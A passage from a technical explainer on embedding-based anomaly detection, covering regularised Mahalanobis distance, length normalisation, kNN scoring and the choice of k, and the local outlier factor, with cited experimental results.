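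As λ grows, λ·s_λ(z) approaches ‖z − μ‖², so the ranking becomes that of plain Euclidean distance from the mean. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) compared values of λ between these two extremes and found that λ = 1 worked well for every network and dataset they tried. This is weak support for using 1 elsewhere, because they compared the values on test data and their features were the largest and smallest standardised activations at each layer rather than ordinary embeddings.

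The right λ also depends on the scale of the embeddings. After length normalisation, the coordinate variances sum to at most 1. In 768 dimensions they average at most 0.0013, so λ = 0.1 would be much larger than nearly all of them and make the distance close to Euclidean.

A very small λ strongly affects the score when n is at most d. *Visual Anomaly Detection for Reliable Robotic Implantation of Flexible Microelectrode Array* (2025) adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to keep the covariance invertible. Any direction in which S has zero variance then gets a weight of 1/λ, which is very large. The score therefore mostly measures how far an input lies outside the span of the reference vectors, much like the residual from a PCA that keeps every available component. A pseudoinverse gives these directions no weight, so the two fixes for a singular covariance can produce very different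 detectors.

With only ID data, one way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one that gives held-out ID embeddings the highest average log-density. The log det term has to be included, or the largest λ will always score highest. This finds the Gaussian that best describes normal data, which is a reasonable goal but not quite the same as detecting anomalies.

#### Ledoit–Wolf and OAS shrinkage

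Shrinkage mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix:

S_ρ = (1 − ρ)S + ρv̄I,

where v̄ is the average variance and ρ lies between 0 and 1. It ranks inputs exactly as adding λ = ρv̄/(1 − ρ) to the diagonal of S does. The advantage is that ρ has no units and that formulas exist for choosing it.

Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) both estimate the ρ that minimises the expected squared error between S_ρ and the true covariance, and neither requires anomalies. OAS assumes Gaussian data, which can make its choice of ρ more accurate for small samples if the assumption holds.

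Both formulas are designed to estimate the covariance accurately, but the score uses its inverse. Errors in the largest variances dominate the squared error, even though the smallest variances affect the score most. When a few directions hold most of the variance, v̄ is far above the typical vᵢ, so even a small ρ can make the variances of many directions nearly equal. In the two-direction example, v̄ is about 2, and ρ = 0.03 is enough to reverse the ranking.

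Shrinkage still helps greatly when data is scarce. Talur and colleagues compared a pseudoinverse with three regularised estimates on 768-dimensional embeddings. The numbers are AUROCs averaged over 20 runs:

| Vectors used | Dataset | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, ρ = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | ROSTD, coarse | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| 25 | SNIPS | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
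| 60 | ROSTD | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| 750 | CLINC150 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| 1,500 | CLINC150 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

Regularising the covariance mattered much more than the choice of regularisation method. On the three smallest sets, the differences between the regularised estimates were well within the run-to-run variation. Regularising no longer helped at 1,500 vectors, where the sample covariance has an ordinary inverse.

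These encoders had been fine-tuned on the labelled classes, and the scores used class means, so the results may not transfer to a frozen encoder. Rippel and colleagues provide the closest one-class evidence. They used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage with a single Gaussian in all their Mahalanobis experiments on product photographs, including the one that reached 0.967. Ledoit–Wolf seems a sensible default, mainly because it has no parameters to tune.

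#### Diagonal covariance

A diagonal covariance keeps only the variance of each coordinate and sets every correlation to zero. The score becomes the squared Euclidean distance from the mean after each coordinate is standardised. A diagonal covariance requires d estimates instead of d(d + 1)/2, or 768 instead of 295,296 when d = 768, so it remains stable with very few vectors.

The drawback is that the detector ignores correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates normally rise and fall together, an input with one high and the other low still looks ordinary. This probably explains why the diagonal version did much worse than the full covariance on the product photographs. In the table above, the diagonal version did as well as shrinkage up to 60 vectors and fell slightly behind after that, as expected if correlations are useful but take data to estimate.

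#### PCA truncation

Keeping only the r leading principal components makes the covariance invertible as long as r is less than n. This gives the leading directions their full weight and the rest zero weight. Adding λ instead reduces the weights gradually, so a large enough deviation along a trailing direction can still raise the score.

Truncation made thresholds more reliable in Rippel and colleagues' experiments. With the small network and the enlarged training set, keeping 99% of the variance reduced false alarms from 13.5% to 5.8%, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.932 to 0.903.

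#### Minimum covariance determinant

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is meant for contaminated data. It looks for the subset of reference vectors, often just over half of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset. A few distant anomalies are then unlikely to distort these estimates.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) shows that such stretching can shrink the Mahalanobis distance to OOD points when outlying training features drift towards them. However, MCD is a poor choice for clean embeddings in many dimensions, because it discards up to half of the data when n is already too small. In simulations with 5,000 vectors, Maciejewski and colleagues found that MCD left new ID points even further from the fitted model than the ordinary covariance did. This happened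 even with more than five times as many vectors as dimensions, a common rule of thumb for using MCD safely.

### When plain Euclidean distance does better

Regularisation moves the Mahalanobis distance towards Euclidean distance, so it matters which end of that range is better. The evidence conflicts.

Kamoi and Kobayashi's results favour Mahalanobis distance over Euclidean distance, and the advantage came from directions that the classifier hardly used. In their experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the global Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.893 for Euclidean distance from the mean. Using only components 10 to 512, which are nearly useless for classification, also gave 0.939. Using only the first nine components, with class means, gave 0.881.

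Maciejewski and colleagues got different results with two other networks. They measured the distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance shared by all classes. CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10, has 100 other classes.

| ID data | OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Full shared covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 |
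| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 |

Euclidean distance performed better in three of the four comparisons. A shortage of data does not explain this, since the shared covariance was estimated from 50,000 images in about 2,000 dimensions.

A better explanation may be that the low-variance directions contain signal for some anomalies and only noise for others. The full covariance hurt detection most when the OOD images were everyday objects and animals similar to the ID ones. Such images probably differ from the ID data along the same main directions that separate the ID classes. The Mahalanobis distance adds hundreds of terms from other directions with equal weight, and their random variation hides the difference. Both distances easily detected images of random noise, and the one with the full covariance detected them perfectly.

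The kind of anomaly cannot fully explain the difference, because the two teams' results conflict even on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. They trained different ResNets, and one measured Euclidean distance from the overall mean while the other used class means. The structure of the embeddings seems to matter as much as the kind of anomaly. Someone with only ID data can at least compute both scores and inspect the inputs on which they disagree.

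### Embedding length and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis distance's performance also varies widely between encoders. Müller and Hein tested it on two strong ImageNet classifiers using NINCO, a set of OOD photographs that its creators had checked for stray ID images. The FPR95 was 31.3% for the vision transformer ViT-augreg and 58.2% for SwinV2, although SwinV2 classified ImageNet more accurately.

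They traced the problem to the lengths of the embeddings. If embeddings are Gaussian in many dimensions, their lengths should all be close to √(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²). SwinV2's embedding lengths varied much more, both between and within classes. Longer embeddings also got higher scores, whether the image was ID or OOD.

Müller and Hein tested the effect of embedding length by rescaling the OOD embeddings without changing their direction. The detector flagged every OOD image when the embeddings were twice their original length, but at half the length it classified them all as normal, as it did the zero vector.

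This last result is possible because a typical ID embedding lies well away from its class mean. It scores about d, which is 1,024 for SwinV2, because small deviations in 1,024 directions add up. The zero vector scores μ_cᵀΣ_w⁻¹μ_c for the nearest class, and if that is below about 1,024, it scores as more normal than most ID images. Blank or single-colour images can also pass as normal, because they tend to produce weak activations and therefore embeddings near zero.

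The remedy, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to divide every embedding by its length before estimating the class means and covariance, and to do the same to each new input. They tested it on 44 ImageNet models with five OOD datasets. The average FPR95 was:

| Detector | Original embeddings | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, class means | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |
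| kNN | – | 48.9% |

On NINCO alone, the Mahalanobis distance improved from 53.8% to 42.9%. The overall average is strongly influenced by one model, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which went from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the mean improvement falls from 7.6 percentage points to about 6.6.

Three models, an ordinary ResNet-50 and two sizes of ViT-augreg, got worse by two to three points each. The ViT-augreg embeddings already had nearly constant lengths and looked close to Gaussian, so normalisation had little to correct.

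Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with artificial images such as noise and plain colours, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. Three models that they highlight failed 5, 10 and 14 tests before normalisation and none after it. But in the full results, 20 of the 39 models still failed at least one test after normalisation, and one ConvNeXt model only improved from 16 failures to 15.

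All of these experiments used class labels, so they do not directly show that normalisation helps a single global Gaussian. Part of the benefit came from making the spread of the classes more alike, which helps a covariance shared by all classes but is irrelevant to a global Gaussian, which has no separate classes. The argument about the zero vector still applies, because it requires only a mean, a covariance and many dimensions. Normalisation would therefore probably help a one-class fit on encoders whose embeddings vary widely in length, but the size of the gain is unknown.

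A user can check for the problem with ID data alone. Normalisation is worth trying if length and score are strongly correlated on the held-out set, or if the lengths vary much more than those of vectors drawn at random from the fitted Gaussian. But it also removes any real information in the length. For example, Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs often had longer embeddings than ID ones, and scaling every vector to length 1 removes that difference.

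### Several clusters

A single Gaussian has one centre, so it fits badly when normal data forms several groups. Suppose two equal clusters have their centres at −5 and +5 along one axis, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 1 + 25 = 26. Along that axis, the scores are:

| Position | Where it lies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the empty gap | 0 |
| 5 | At a cluster centre | 0.96 |
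| 10 | Five standard deviations beyond a cluster | 3.85 |

The middle of the gap between the two clusters scores lowest. A point far outside both clusters also looks fairly normal, because it lies less than two overall standard deviations from the mean.

This matters more when there are more clusters. The centres of K clusters span at most K − 1 directions, and the variance is inflated only within that span. With ten clusters in 768 dimensions, at least 759 directions are unaffected, and an anomaly that deviates along them can still get a high score. With many hundreds of clusters, there may be no unaffected directions. An anomaly that mixes features of two normal groups is the hardest case, since it may differ from them only along the inflated directions.

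One solution is to fit a separate mean and covariance to each cluster, as in a mixture of Gaussians. But each covariance is then estimated from only its own cluster's vectors, which brings back the finite-sample problem. With 2,048 dimensions and 5,000 images in each CIFAR-10 class, Maciejewski and colleagues found a far larger gap between training and test distances for separate covariances than for a shared one. Müller and Hein write that attempts to fit such mixtures to existing ImageNet networks have not yet succeeded.

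A less demanding compromise is to find the cluster centres with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without labels. The user subtracts the nearest centre from each reference vector and estimates one shared covariance from all n differences. This is the class-means score with clusters in place of classes. Müller and Hein tested it on a contrastively trained ResNet-50 with 100, 500 and 1,000 clusters and got an FPR95 of 66.0%, 65.7% and 67.8% respectively. The number of clusters made little difference over that range, but the detector was not strong at any setting.

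The shared covariance remains a weakness if the clusters differ in spread. If one has a variance of 0.01 and another of 1.99 along some direction, an equal mix gives a shared variance of 1. That direction then adds only 0.25 to the score of a point five standard deviations from the tight cluster's mean, but 1.99 to the score of an ordinary member of the wide cluster, one standard deviation from its mean.

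## Scoring by nearest-neighbour distance and choosing k

A nearest-neighbour detector handles several clusters without finding them or estimating their shapes. It stores the n reference embeddings, finds the k closest to a new embedding z, and computes a score from their distances to z.

Scoring by nearest-neighbour distance is much older than deep networks. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, applied it to embeddings from a frozen ResNet trained on ImageNet, at a time when most papers on image anomaly detection did not include kNN as a baseline. They took each CIFAR-10 class in turn as ID data and the other nine as OOD. The mean AUROC was 0.925, against 0.901 for the best detector that learned its own features. ImageNet contains many objects similar to those in CIFAR-10, which probably helped. But kNN also beat that detector on aerial photographs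 (0.922 against 0.832) and on microscope images of white blood cells (0.829 against 0.605).

### Two ways to combine the distances

Let rⱼ(z) be the distance from z to its j-th nearest reference vector. The two common scores are:

- Distance to the k-th neighbour: s(z) = rₖ(z)
- Mean distance: s(z) = (r₁(z) + … + rₖ(z))/k

A point can be scored by its distance to its kth nearest neighbour or by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours. Xiao and Fan credit the first method to a 2000 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues, and PyOD uses it by default, with k = 5. Bergman and colleagues used a variant of the second that averages squared distances.

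The two scores can disagree when a new input lies beside a few stray reference points, such as mislabelled images. Suppose k = 5 and an anomaly happens to lie next to three strays:

| Input | Distances to its five nearest neighbours | k-th distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly beside three strays | 1, 1, 1, 10, 10 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Normal input | 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 7 | 6.0 |

The k-th distance correctly ranks the anomaly higher, while the mean distance ranks it lower. Fewer than k strays do not affect the k-th distance, but it fails abruptly once there are k. With k = 3, the anomaly would score 1 on both measures.

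The choice matters less when strays are rare. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that the two scores performed about equally well with ImageNet as the in-distribution data and the best k for each score. Their encoders were trained on the in-distribution data with class labels, so they were not general-purpose.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

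On length-normalised embeddings, Euclidean and cosine distance give the same k-th neighbour. If c is the cosine distance to that neighbour (one minus the cosine similarity), the Euclidean score is √(2c). This score increases with c, so both distances rank inputs identically and give the same AUROC and FPR95.

The result also holds for the mean of squared Euclidean distances, which is twice the mean cosine distance, but it can fail for the mean of unsquared distances. For example, an input with Euclidean distances 0.2 and 1.0 has a lower mean than one with distances 0.65 and 0.65 (0.60 against 0.65), but a higher mean cosine distance (0.26 against 0.21).

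Normalising the embeddings' length can matter far more than the choice between the two distances. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, normalising lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. The ID embeddings were longer than the OOD ones, and long vectors tend to lie far apart even when their directions are similar, so normal images had misleadingly large kNN distances. Müller and Hein found the opposite pattern of lengths in other networks, and Bergman and colleagues got their 0.925 without normalising, so the size of the benefit depends on the encoder.

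### From distance to density

The distance to the k-th neighbour also gives an estimate of how densely the reference data is packed around z. A ball centred on z with radius rₖ(z) reaches k of the n reference vectors, so it holds a share of about k/n of the ID distribution. In m dimensions its volume is V_m rₖ(z)^m, where V_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Dividing the share by the volume gives

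p̂(z) = k / (n V_m rₖ(z)^m),

log p̂(z) = log k − log n − log V_m − m log rₖ(z).

If k, n and m are fixed, only the last term depends on the input, so ranking inputs from largest to smallest distance is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest estimated density.

The right m is the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the embeddings vary around a given point. It is usually smaller than the number of coordinates. Embeddings with 768 coordinates may vary in only 20 directions around any given point, just as a sheet of paper in a room is two-dimensional. The local intrinsic dimension determines how quickly the number of reference vectors inside a ball increases with its radius. The formula fails for an anomaly that lies off the sheet, because the data has no density there to estimate, but the anomaly's nearest-neighbour distance still grows as it moves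 away.

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the kNN estimate does not assume that the data is Gaussian, which Sun and colleagues saw as a major advantage. Their best ImageNet encoder had an FPR95 of 38.5% with kNN and 63.2% with a Mahalanobis distance that used class means. However, the Mahalanobis distance did better on average across Müller and Hein's 44 models.

Sun and colleagues also proved that a threshold on rₖ matches the best possible decision rule based on the estimated densities, if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where ID data is rare. Real anomalies are seldom so evenly spread, and the density estimate may also be poor. One term in their error bound is (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which has to approach zero for the bound to be useful. With k = 50 and n = 50,000, it is 0.99 for m = 512 and still 0.70 for m = 20. The kNN distance is therefore safer to use for ranking inputs than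 for measuring density.

### Why k often matters little

Solving the density formula for the distance gives

rₖ(z) = (k / (n p(z) V_m))^(1/m).

Going from k = 1 to k = 10 therefore multiplies the radius by 10^(1/m). Cutting the reference set to 1% of its size multiplies it by 100^(1/m) if k stays the same:

| Intrinsic dimension | Increase in radius, k from 1 to 10 | Increase in radius, reference set cut to 1% |
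|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 151% |
| 20 | 12% | 26% |
| 50 | 5% | 10% |

In 20 dimensions, a ball's radius needs to grow by only 12% for the ball to hold ten times as many points. If the intrinsic dimension is the same everywhere, raising k increases every input's distance by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Real data can depart from this. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (Wilkinghoff and Tan, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which the dimension m varies between regions. Increasing k then lengthens distances more in low-dimensional regions than in high-dimensional ones, which changes the ranking of some inputs. Adding reference data can change the ranking for the same reason.

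A larger k also reduces noise. The distance to a single nearest neighbour depends heavily on which examples happened to enter the reference set. In the idealised model with m = 20, the standard deviation of this noise is about 6% of the distance for k = 1 and 1.6% for k = 10. This matters for subtle anomalies, because a tenfold drop in density lengthens the distance by only 12%. Wilkinghoff and Tan show that collecting more reference data does not remove the noise if k stays fixed.

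### Choosing k

Anomalies in the reference set put a lower limit on k. If the set contains five nearly identical faulty images, a new image like them will have five very close neighbours, so k has to be at least 6 for the k-th distance to be large.

Small groups of normal data set an upper limit on k. Wilkinghoff and Tan used k = 1 on machine recordings, where each reference set had 990 recordings from one domain, such as one set of operating conditions, and 10 from another. If k is above 10, the k nearest neighbours of a normal recording from the smaller group must include some from the larger group, and the recording may score as anomalous. No value of k can distinguish ten mislabelled recordings from a legitimate group of ten, so someone has to listen to them.

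Both limits depend on n. Doubling the reference set by drawing more data from the same source roughly doubles the number of members in each group and the number of strays, so a value of k means little without n. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose these by validation:

| ID data | Reference vectors | k | k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% |
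| ImageNet, 1% sample | about 13,000 | 10 | 0.08% |
| ImageNet, all | about 1.3 million | 1,000 | 0.08% |

The best k for ImageNet shrank in proportion to the reference set, which supports choosing k as a fraction of the set's size, n. But the best fraction also varies between datasets, since the two CIFAR rows have the same n but different values of k. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, likewise varied k with the same network architecture, using 5 for spoken keywords and 100 for sounds such as coughs.

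Copying Sun and colleagues' large values of k would be risky with a frozen general-purpose encoder. Training with labels pulls the embeddings of each class together, and an ImageNet class has about 1,000 images, so even at k = 1,000 nearly all the neighbours can come from the same class. Unlabelled normal data may contain much smaller groups. Studies with frozen encoders have tended to use a small k. Xiao and Fan set k = 3 for reference sets of 3,000 to about 29,000 texts, and Bergman and colleagues found that k = 2 was usually best for images, though the differences were small.

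The most direct recent test is in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*. Bershtman and Cohen computed embeddings with frozen TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, and scored them by the mean distance to k neighbours. The AUROCs are averages over 47 datasets:

| k | Clean reference set | Contaminated reference set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.780 |
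| 20 | 0.855 | 0.788 |
| 50 | 0.852 | 0.797 |
| 100 | 0.850 | 0.799 |
| 200 | 0.848 | 0.797 |

On clean data, a fortyfold increase in k lowered the AUROC by only about one percentage point. On contaminated data, increasing k from 5 to 50 raised it by almost three. This fits the argument about strays, but part of the gain may come from the weighting used in the contaminated runs. There, the detector gave less weight to reference vectors far from their own k nearest neighbours, and a larger k may have helped it identify the contaminants.

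That weighting is an alternative to relying on k alone. At k = 50, it raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.797 on contaminated data and lowered it from 0.852 to 0.845 on clean data. Bergman and colleagues used a cruder remedy, removing the half of the reference set with the largest kNN distances. This improved detection on contaminated CIFAR-10 but could easily delete a rare normal group.

Too large a k can also make a real shift harder to detect. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks on simulated radar images. For four of these networks, they report how often kNN flagged real images, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of ID images. On average, kNN flagged 88% of real images taken from a much higher angle with k = 1 and 75% with k = 100. For real images taken from the usual angles, the share fell from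 27% to 20%. They do not consider the differences significant, but the share was lowest at k = 100 for all four networks on both sets. kNN flagged every image of random noise at every value of k.

Two tests of k on time series, both using encoders trained for the task, gave mixed results. In *PaAno* (2026), AUROC changed by less than one percentage point between k = 1 and k = 10. In *COMET* (2026), k = 1 performed worst on four datasets, and the best k ranged from 3 to 20.

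For a clean reference set of a few thousand frozen embeddings, a k of about 5 seems a sensible starting point. A larger k is worth trying if the set may contain anomalies, as long as the smallest groups of normal examples each have well over k members.

### Distance concentration and hubs

In many dimensions, distances between random points become nearly equal. This effect, called distance concentration, could make the notion of a nearest neighbour almost meaningless. Suppose embeddings follow a standard Gaussian in m dimensions. The squared distance between two of them averages 2m, with a standard deviation of √(8m), so its relative variation is √(2/m). For a typical new point and 10,000 reference vectors, the distances are roughly:

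| Dimensions | Typical distance | Distance to the nearest vector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 36.0 |

With 20 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is about half as far away as a random reference vector. With 768, it is only 8% closer.

High dimensions also produce hubs, reference vectors that are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. In the Gaussian example, a reference vector x has an average squared distance of m + ‖x‖² from new points, so a vector slightly closer to the centre is also slightly closer to new points on average. When all distances are similar, that small difference is enough to make it a near neighbour of many points, while some other vectors are near neighbours of none.

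A hub that is a typical normal example does limited harm because the score uses only its distance, though it makes kNN behave a little more like distance from the centre. A mislabelled hub is worse because it can lower the scores of many anomalies, especially with k = 1. The user can find hubs by counting how often each reference vector appears among the k nearest neighbours of the held-out ID embeddings. The average count is k times the number of held-out embeddings divided by n, so a vector with 50 times that count is worth inspecting.

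Length normalisation removes the advantage of short vectors, but some hubs remain. For unit vectors with mean μ, the average squared distance from one of them, x, to the whole set is 2 − 2x·μ, so vectors that point towards the mean are still closer to the others on average. Subtracting the mean before normalising largely removes this advantage, but the normalisation then discards each vector's distance from the mean.

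Neither effect depends directly on the number of coordinates. For Gaussian data whose principal directions have variances vᵢ, the relative variation of squared distances is √(2/D), where

D = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ².

If 20 of 768 dimensions have variance 1 and the other 748 have variance 0.001, D is about 21.5, so distances are about as spread out as they would be in 21 or 22 dimensions of equal variance. Full whitening would raise D to 768 and make distances concentrate again, which is another reason for caution about whitening before kNN.

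The user can compute D from the reference set, but D describes the data as a whole and can differ from the local intrinsic dimension. Ahmadian and colleagues' estimate for DINO suggests that the local dimension of image embeddings is far below the number of coordinates. Bergman and colleagues' detection results are consistent with this, since kNN worked well on their 2,048-coordinate embeddings with as few as 10 reference images per class. This evidence is indirect, because distance concentration could have affected detection there without ruining it.

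### Cost, memory and smaller reference sets

Exact search compares every new embedding with all n reference vectors, so time and memory grow in proportion to n × d, where d is the number of coordinates per vector. With 32-bit numbers, 50,000 vectors of 768 coordinates take about 0.15 gigabytes. The 1.3 million ImageNet embeddings in Sun and colleagues' experiment, with 2,048 coordinates each, take more than 10 gigabytes. A covariance matrix for them would need 17 megabytes.

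The search can still be fast. Sun and colleagues used an exact index from Faiss, a library for similarity search, and processed each image in 10.5 milliseconds in total, compared with 7.0 milliseconds for a score that needed only the network's output. Exact search is therefore a good default for reference sets of up to a few hundred thousand vectors, and often for larger ones.

Approximate indexes save time by searching only part of the reference set. One common type groups the vectors into cells and searches the few cells closest to the new embedding. It may miss a true neighbour, which can only increase the k-th distance. This error is harmless for anomalies, but it can cause a false alarm for a normal input near the edge of a cell. Indexes that also compress the vectors can return distances that are too large or too small. The threshold should come from held-out scores computed with the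 same index and settings used for new inputs.

Random subsampling is simpler and can work well. With 1% of the ImageNet embeddings and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, Sun and colleagues' FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. For an encoder trained with an ordinary classification loss, it fell slightly, from 54.7% to 54.3%. The main risk is that the sample misses a small group entirely, in which case new members of that group will probably score as anomalous. A 1% sample has about a 60% chance of missing every member of a group of 50.

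A coreset is a subset chosen to represent the whole. One method repeatedly adds the reference vector farthest from those already chosen, so it covers rare groups much better than random sampling does. But it also tends to keep outliers, because they are far from everything else. It also evens out the density, so the distance to the k-th neighbour no longer estimates the density of the original data. The distance to the nearest vector is still a meaningful measure of coverage.

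Another option is to replace the reference set with k-means cluster centres. For single CIFAR-10 classes of 5,000 images, Bergman and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.925 with the full set, 0.916 with ten centres and 0.919 with one. A single centre is the mean, so for one compact class, full kNN improved AUROC by less than one percentage point over scoring by distance from the mean. One centre would summarise more varied data poorly. When nine classes were normal and the tenth was OOD, even the full kNN detector reached only 0.717.

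## Scoring by local outlier factor

A kNN detector applies the same threshold to every input's distance from its neighbours. This works poorly when some groups of normal inputs are tight and others are loose, because an input can be very unusual for a tight group and still be nearer to its neighbours than ordinary members of a loose group are to theirs. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* (2000), compares an input's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours.

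### Building the score

Let N(z) be the k nearest reference vectors to z, and let rₖ(o) be the distance from a reference vector o to its k-th nearest fellow reference vector, which Breunig and colleagues call the k-distance of o. The reachability distance from z to o is

reach(z, o) = max(rₖ(o), ‖z − o‖).

This is the ordinary distance unless z is very close to o, in which case rₖ(o) replaces it. All inputs close to o therefore count as equally far from it, which removes some random variation. The mean reachability distance to the k neighbours is

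R(z) = (1/k) Σ reach(z, o), summed over o in N(z),

and the local reachability density is its inverse, lrd(z) = 1/R(z). The same formulas give R(o) and lrd(o) for each reference vector. LOF is the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to the input's own:

LOF(z) = (1/k) Σ lrd(o)/lrd(z) = (1/k) Σ R(z)/R(o).

For example, take five reference points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with k = 2. The points at 3 and 4 both have R = 1.5, and the point at 2 has R = 1. Two new inputs then score as follows:

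| New input | Two nearest points | Reachability distances | R(z) | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 3.5/1.5 = 2.33 |
| 2.5 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 | (1/1 + 1/1.5)/2 = 0.83 |

The input at 2.5 is only 0.5 from each neighbour, but both neighbours have a k-distance of 1, so its reachability distances are 1.

### What a value near 1 means

LOF is a ratio of distances, so it has no units. Multiplying every coordinate in the example by 1,000 would leave both scores unchanged. A value near 1 means the input is about as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, and a value of 3 means roughly three times as far.

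Breunig and colleagues prove this for points deep inside a cluster, meaning points whose neighbours and neighbours' neighbours all belong to it. If the largest reachability distance in the cluster is 1 + ε times the smallest, the LOF of these points lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. They also bound the LOF of any other point. For example, if a point's reachability distances to its neighbours are all at least four times the largest distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours, and at most six times the smallest, its LOF is between 4 and 6.

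The LOF value that counts as surprising depends on the data. In the original LOF paper's tests on sports statistics, the strongest outlier among German footballers, the league's top scorer, had an LOF of 1.87, while the strongest in one set of ice hockey players reached 6.0.

With embeddings, even a large drop in density may barely raise LOF. Under the kNN density estimate, distances that differ by a factor of L imply densities that differ by a factor of about L^m, where m is the local intrinsic dimension. In 5 dimensions, an LOF of 1.5 means that a point's density is about 8 times lower than its neighbours'. In 20 dimensions, the same score means a density about 3,300 times lower, and a subtle anomaly may score only 1.1.

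### Two clusters of different density

Suppose the reference set has one tight cluster, where neighbours are typically 0.1 apart, and one loose cluster, where they are typically 1.0 apart. Input A lies 0.5 from its neighbours in the tight cluster, and input B lies 1.2 from its neighbours in the loose one.

| Input | kNN distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member, tight cluster | 0.1 | about 1 |
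| Ordinary member, loose cluster | 1.0 | about 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2/1.0 = 1.2 |

kNN ranks B as more anomalous, and LOF ranks A as more anomalous. No kNN threshold can catch A without also flagging ordinary members of the loose cluster. Breunig and colleagues use the same argument against an older distance-based definition of outliers, with clusters of 400 and 100 points.

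The right order depends on what the user means by an anomaly. If the tight cluster contains invoices made from one template and the loose cluster contains personal letters, A could be an invoice with an extra paragraph asking for payment to a new account, and B a slightly eccentric letter. Someone looking for fraud would want A first, because it breaks the pattern of its own group. Someone who wants to know where a model has few similar training examples would prefer kNN's order, which puts B first because it is farther from its nearest neighbours in the reference set.

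The encoder may also have created the difference in spread. If its training required fine distinctions between dogs but not between mushrooms, it may scatter dogs widely and pack mushrooms together. LOF compensates for this, while kNN gives the scattered dogs higher anomaly scores.

The choice between kNN and LOF also affects which normal inputs are wrongly rejected. If the two clusters contain the same number of inputs and the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, kNN will reject about 10% of the loose cluster and almost none of the tight one. LOF should spread the errors more evenly if distances vary by similar proportions within each cluster.

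### Fitting on clean data and scoring new inputs

The original LOF scores the points of a dataset against one another. One-class fitting needs to score new inputs against a fixed reference set. Scikit-learn calls this novelty mode, and the user has to turn it on with `novelty=True` because the default mode can score only the data used for fitting.

In novelty mode, the detector computes rₖ(o) and lrd(o) once for every reference vector o and stores them. A new input's neighbours all come from the reference set, so its score is the same whether it arrives alone or in a batch.

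Fitting takes longer than for kNN, because LOF has to find the neighbours of every reference vector. With 50,000 vectors, an exact search covers about 1.25 billion pairs. After that, each new input needs one neighbour search, as with kNN. Random subsampling should do little harm, because it thins all groups by about the same factor. A coreset that evens out the density is a poor choice, because LOF scores depend on differences in density.

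Scoring the reference set in novelty mode gives misleading values. According to scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor* page, each reference vector then counts as one of its own neighbours. In the page's example, with the values −1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 101.1 and k = 2, the correct LOF of 101.1 is 73.4. In novelty mode, one of its two neighbours is itself, with a density ratio of 1, so its score drops to about 37.9.

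The error is much smaller for larger k. At k = 20, a reference vector's score loses roughly a twentieth of its excess over 1. But the error usually makes outlying vectors look more normal, so a threshold based on these scores would be too low and cause extra false alarms. The attribute `negative_outlier_factor_` holds the correct scores for the reference set, with the sign reversed, but a held-out ID set is still better for setting a threshold.

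### Anomalies that form their own cluster

LOF misses anomalies like the broken camera's 200 grey images when they are part of the fitted data. With k = 20, a typical anomaly's neighbours are all other anomalies with about the same local density, so its LOF is close to 1 however far the anomalies are from the normal data.

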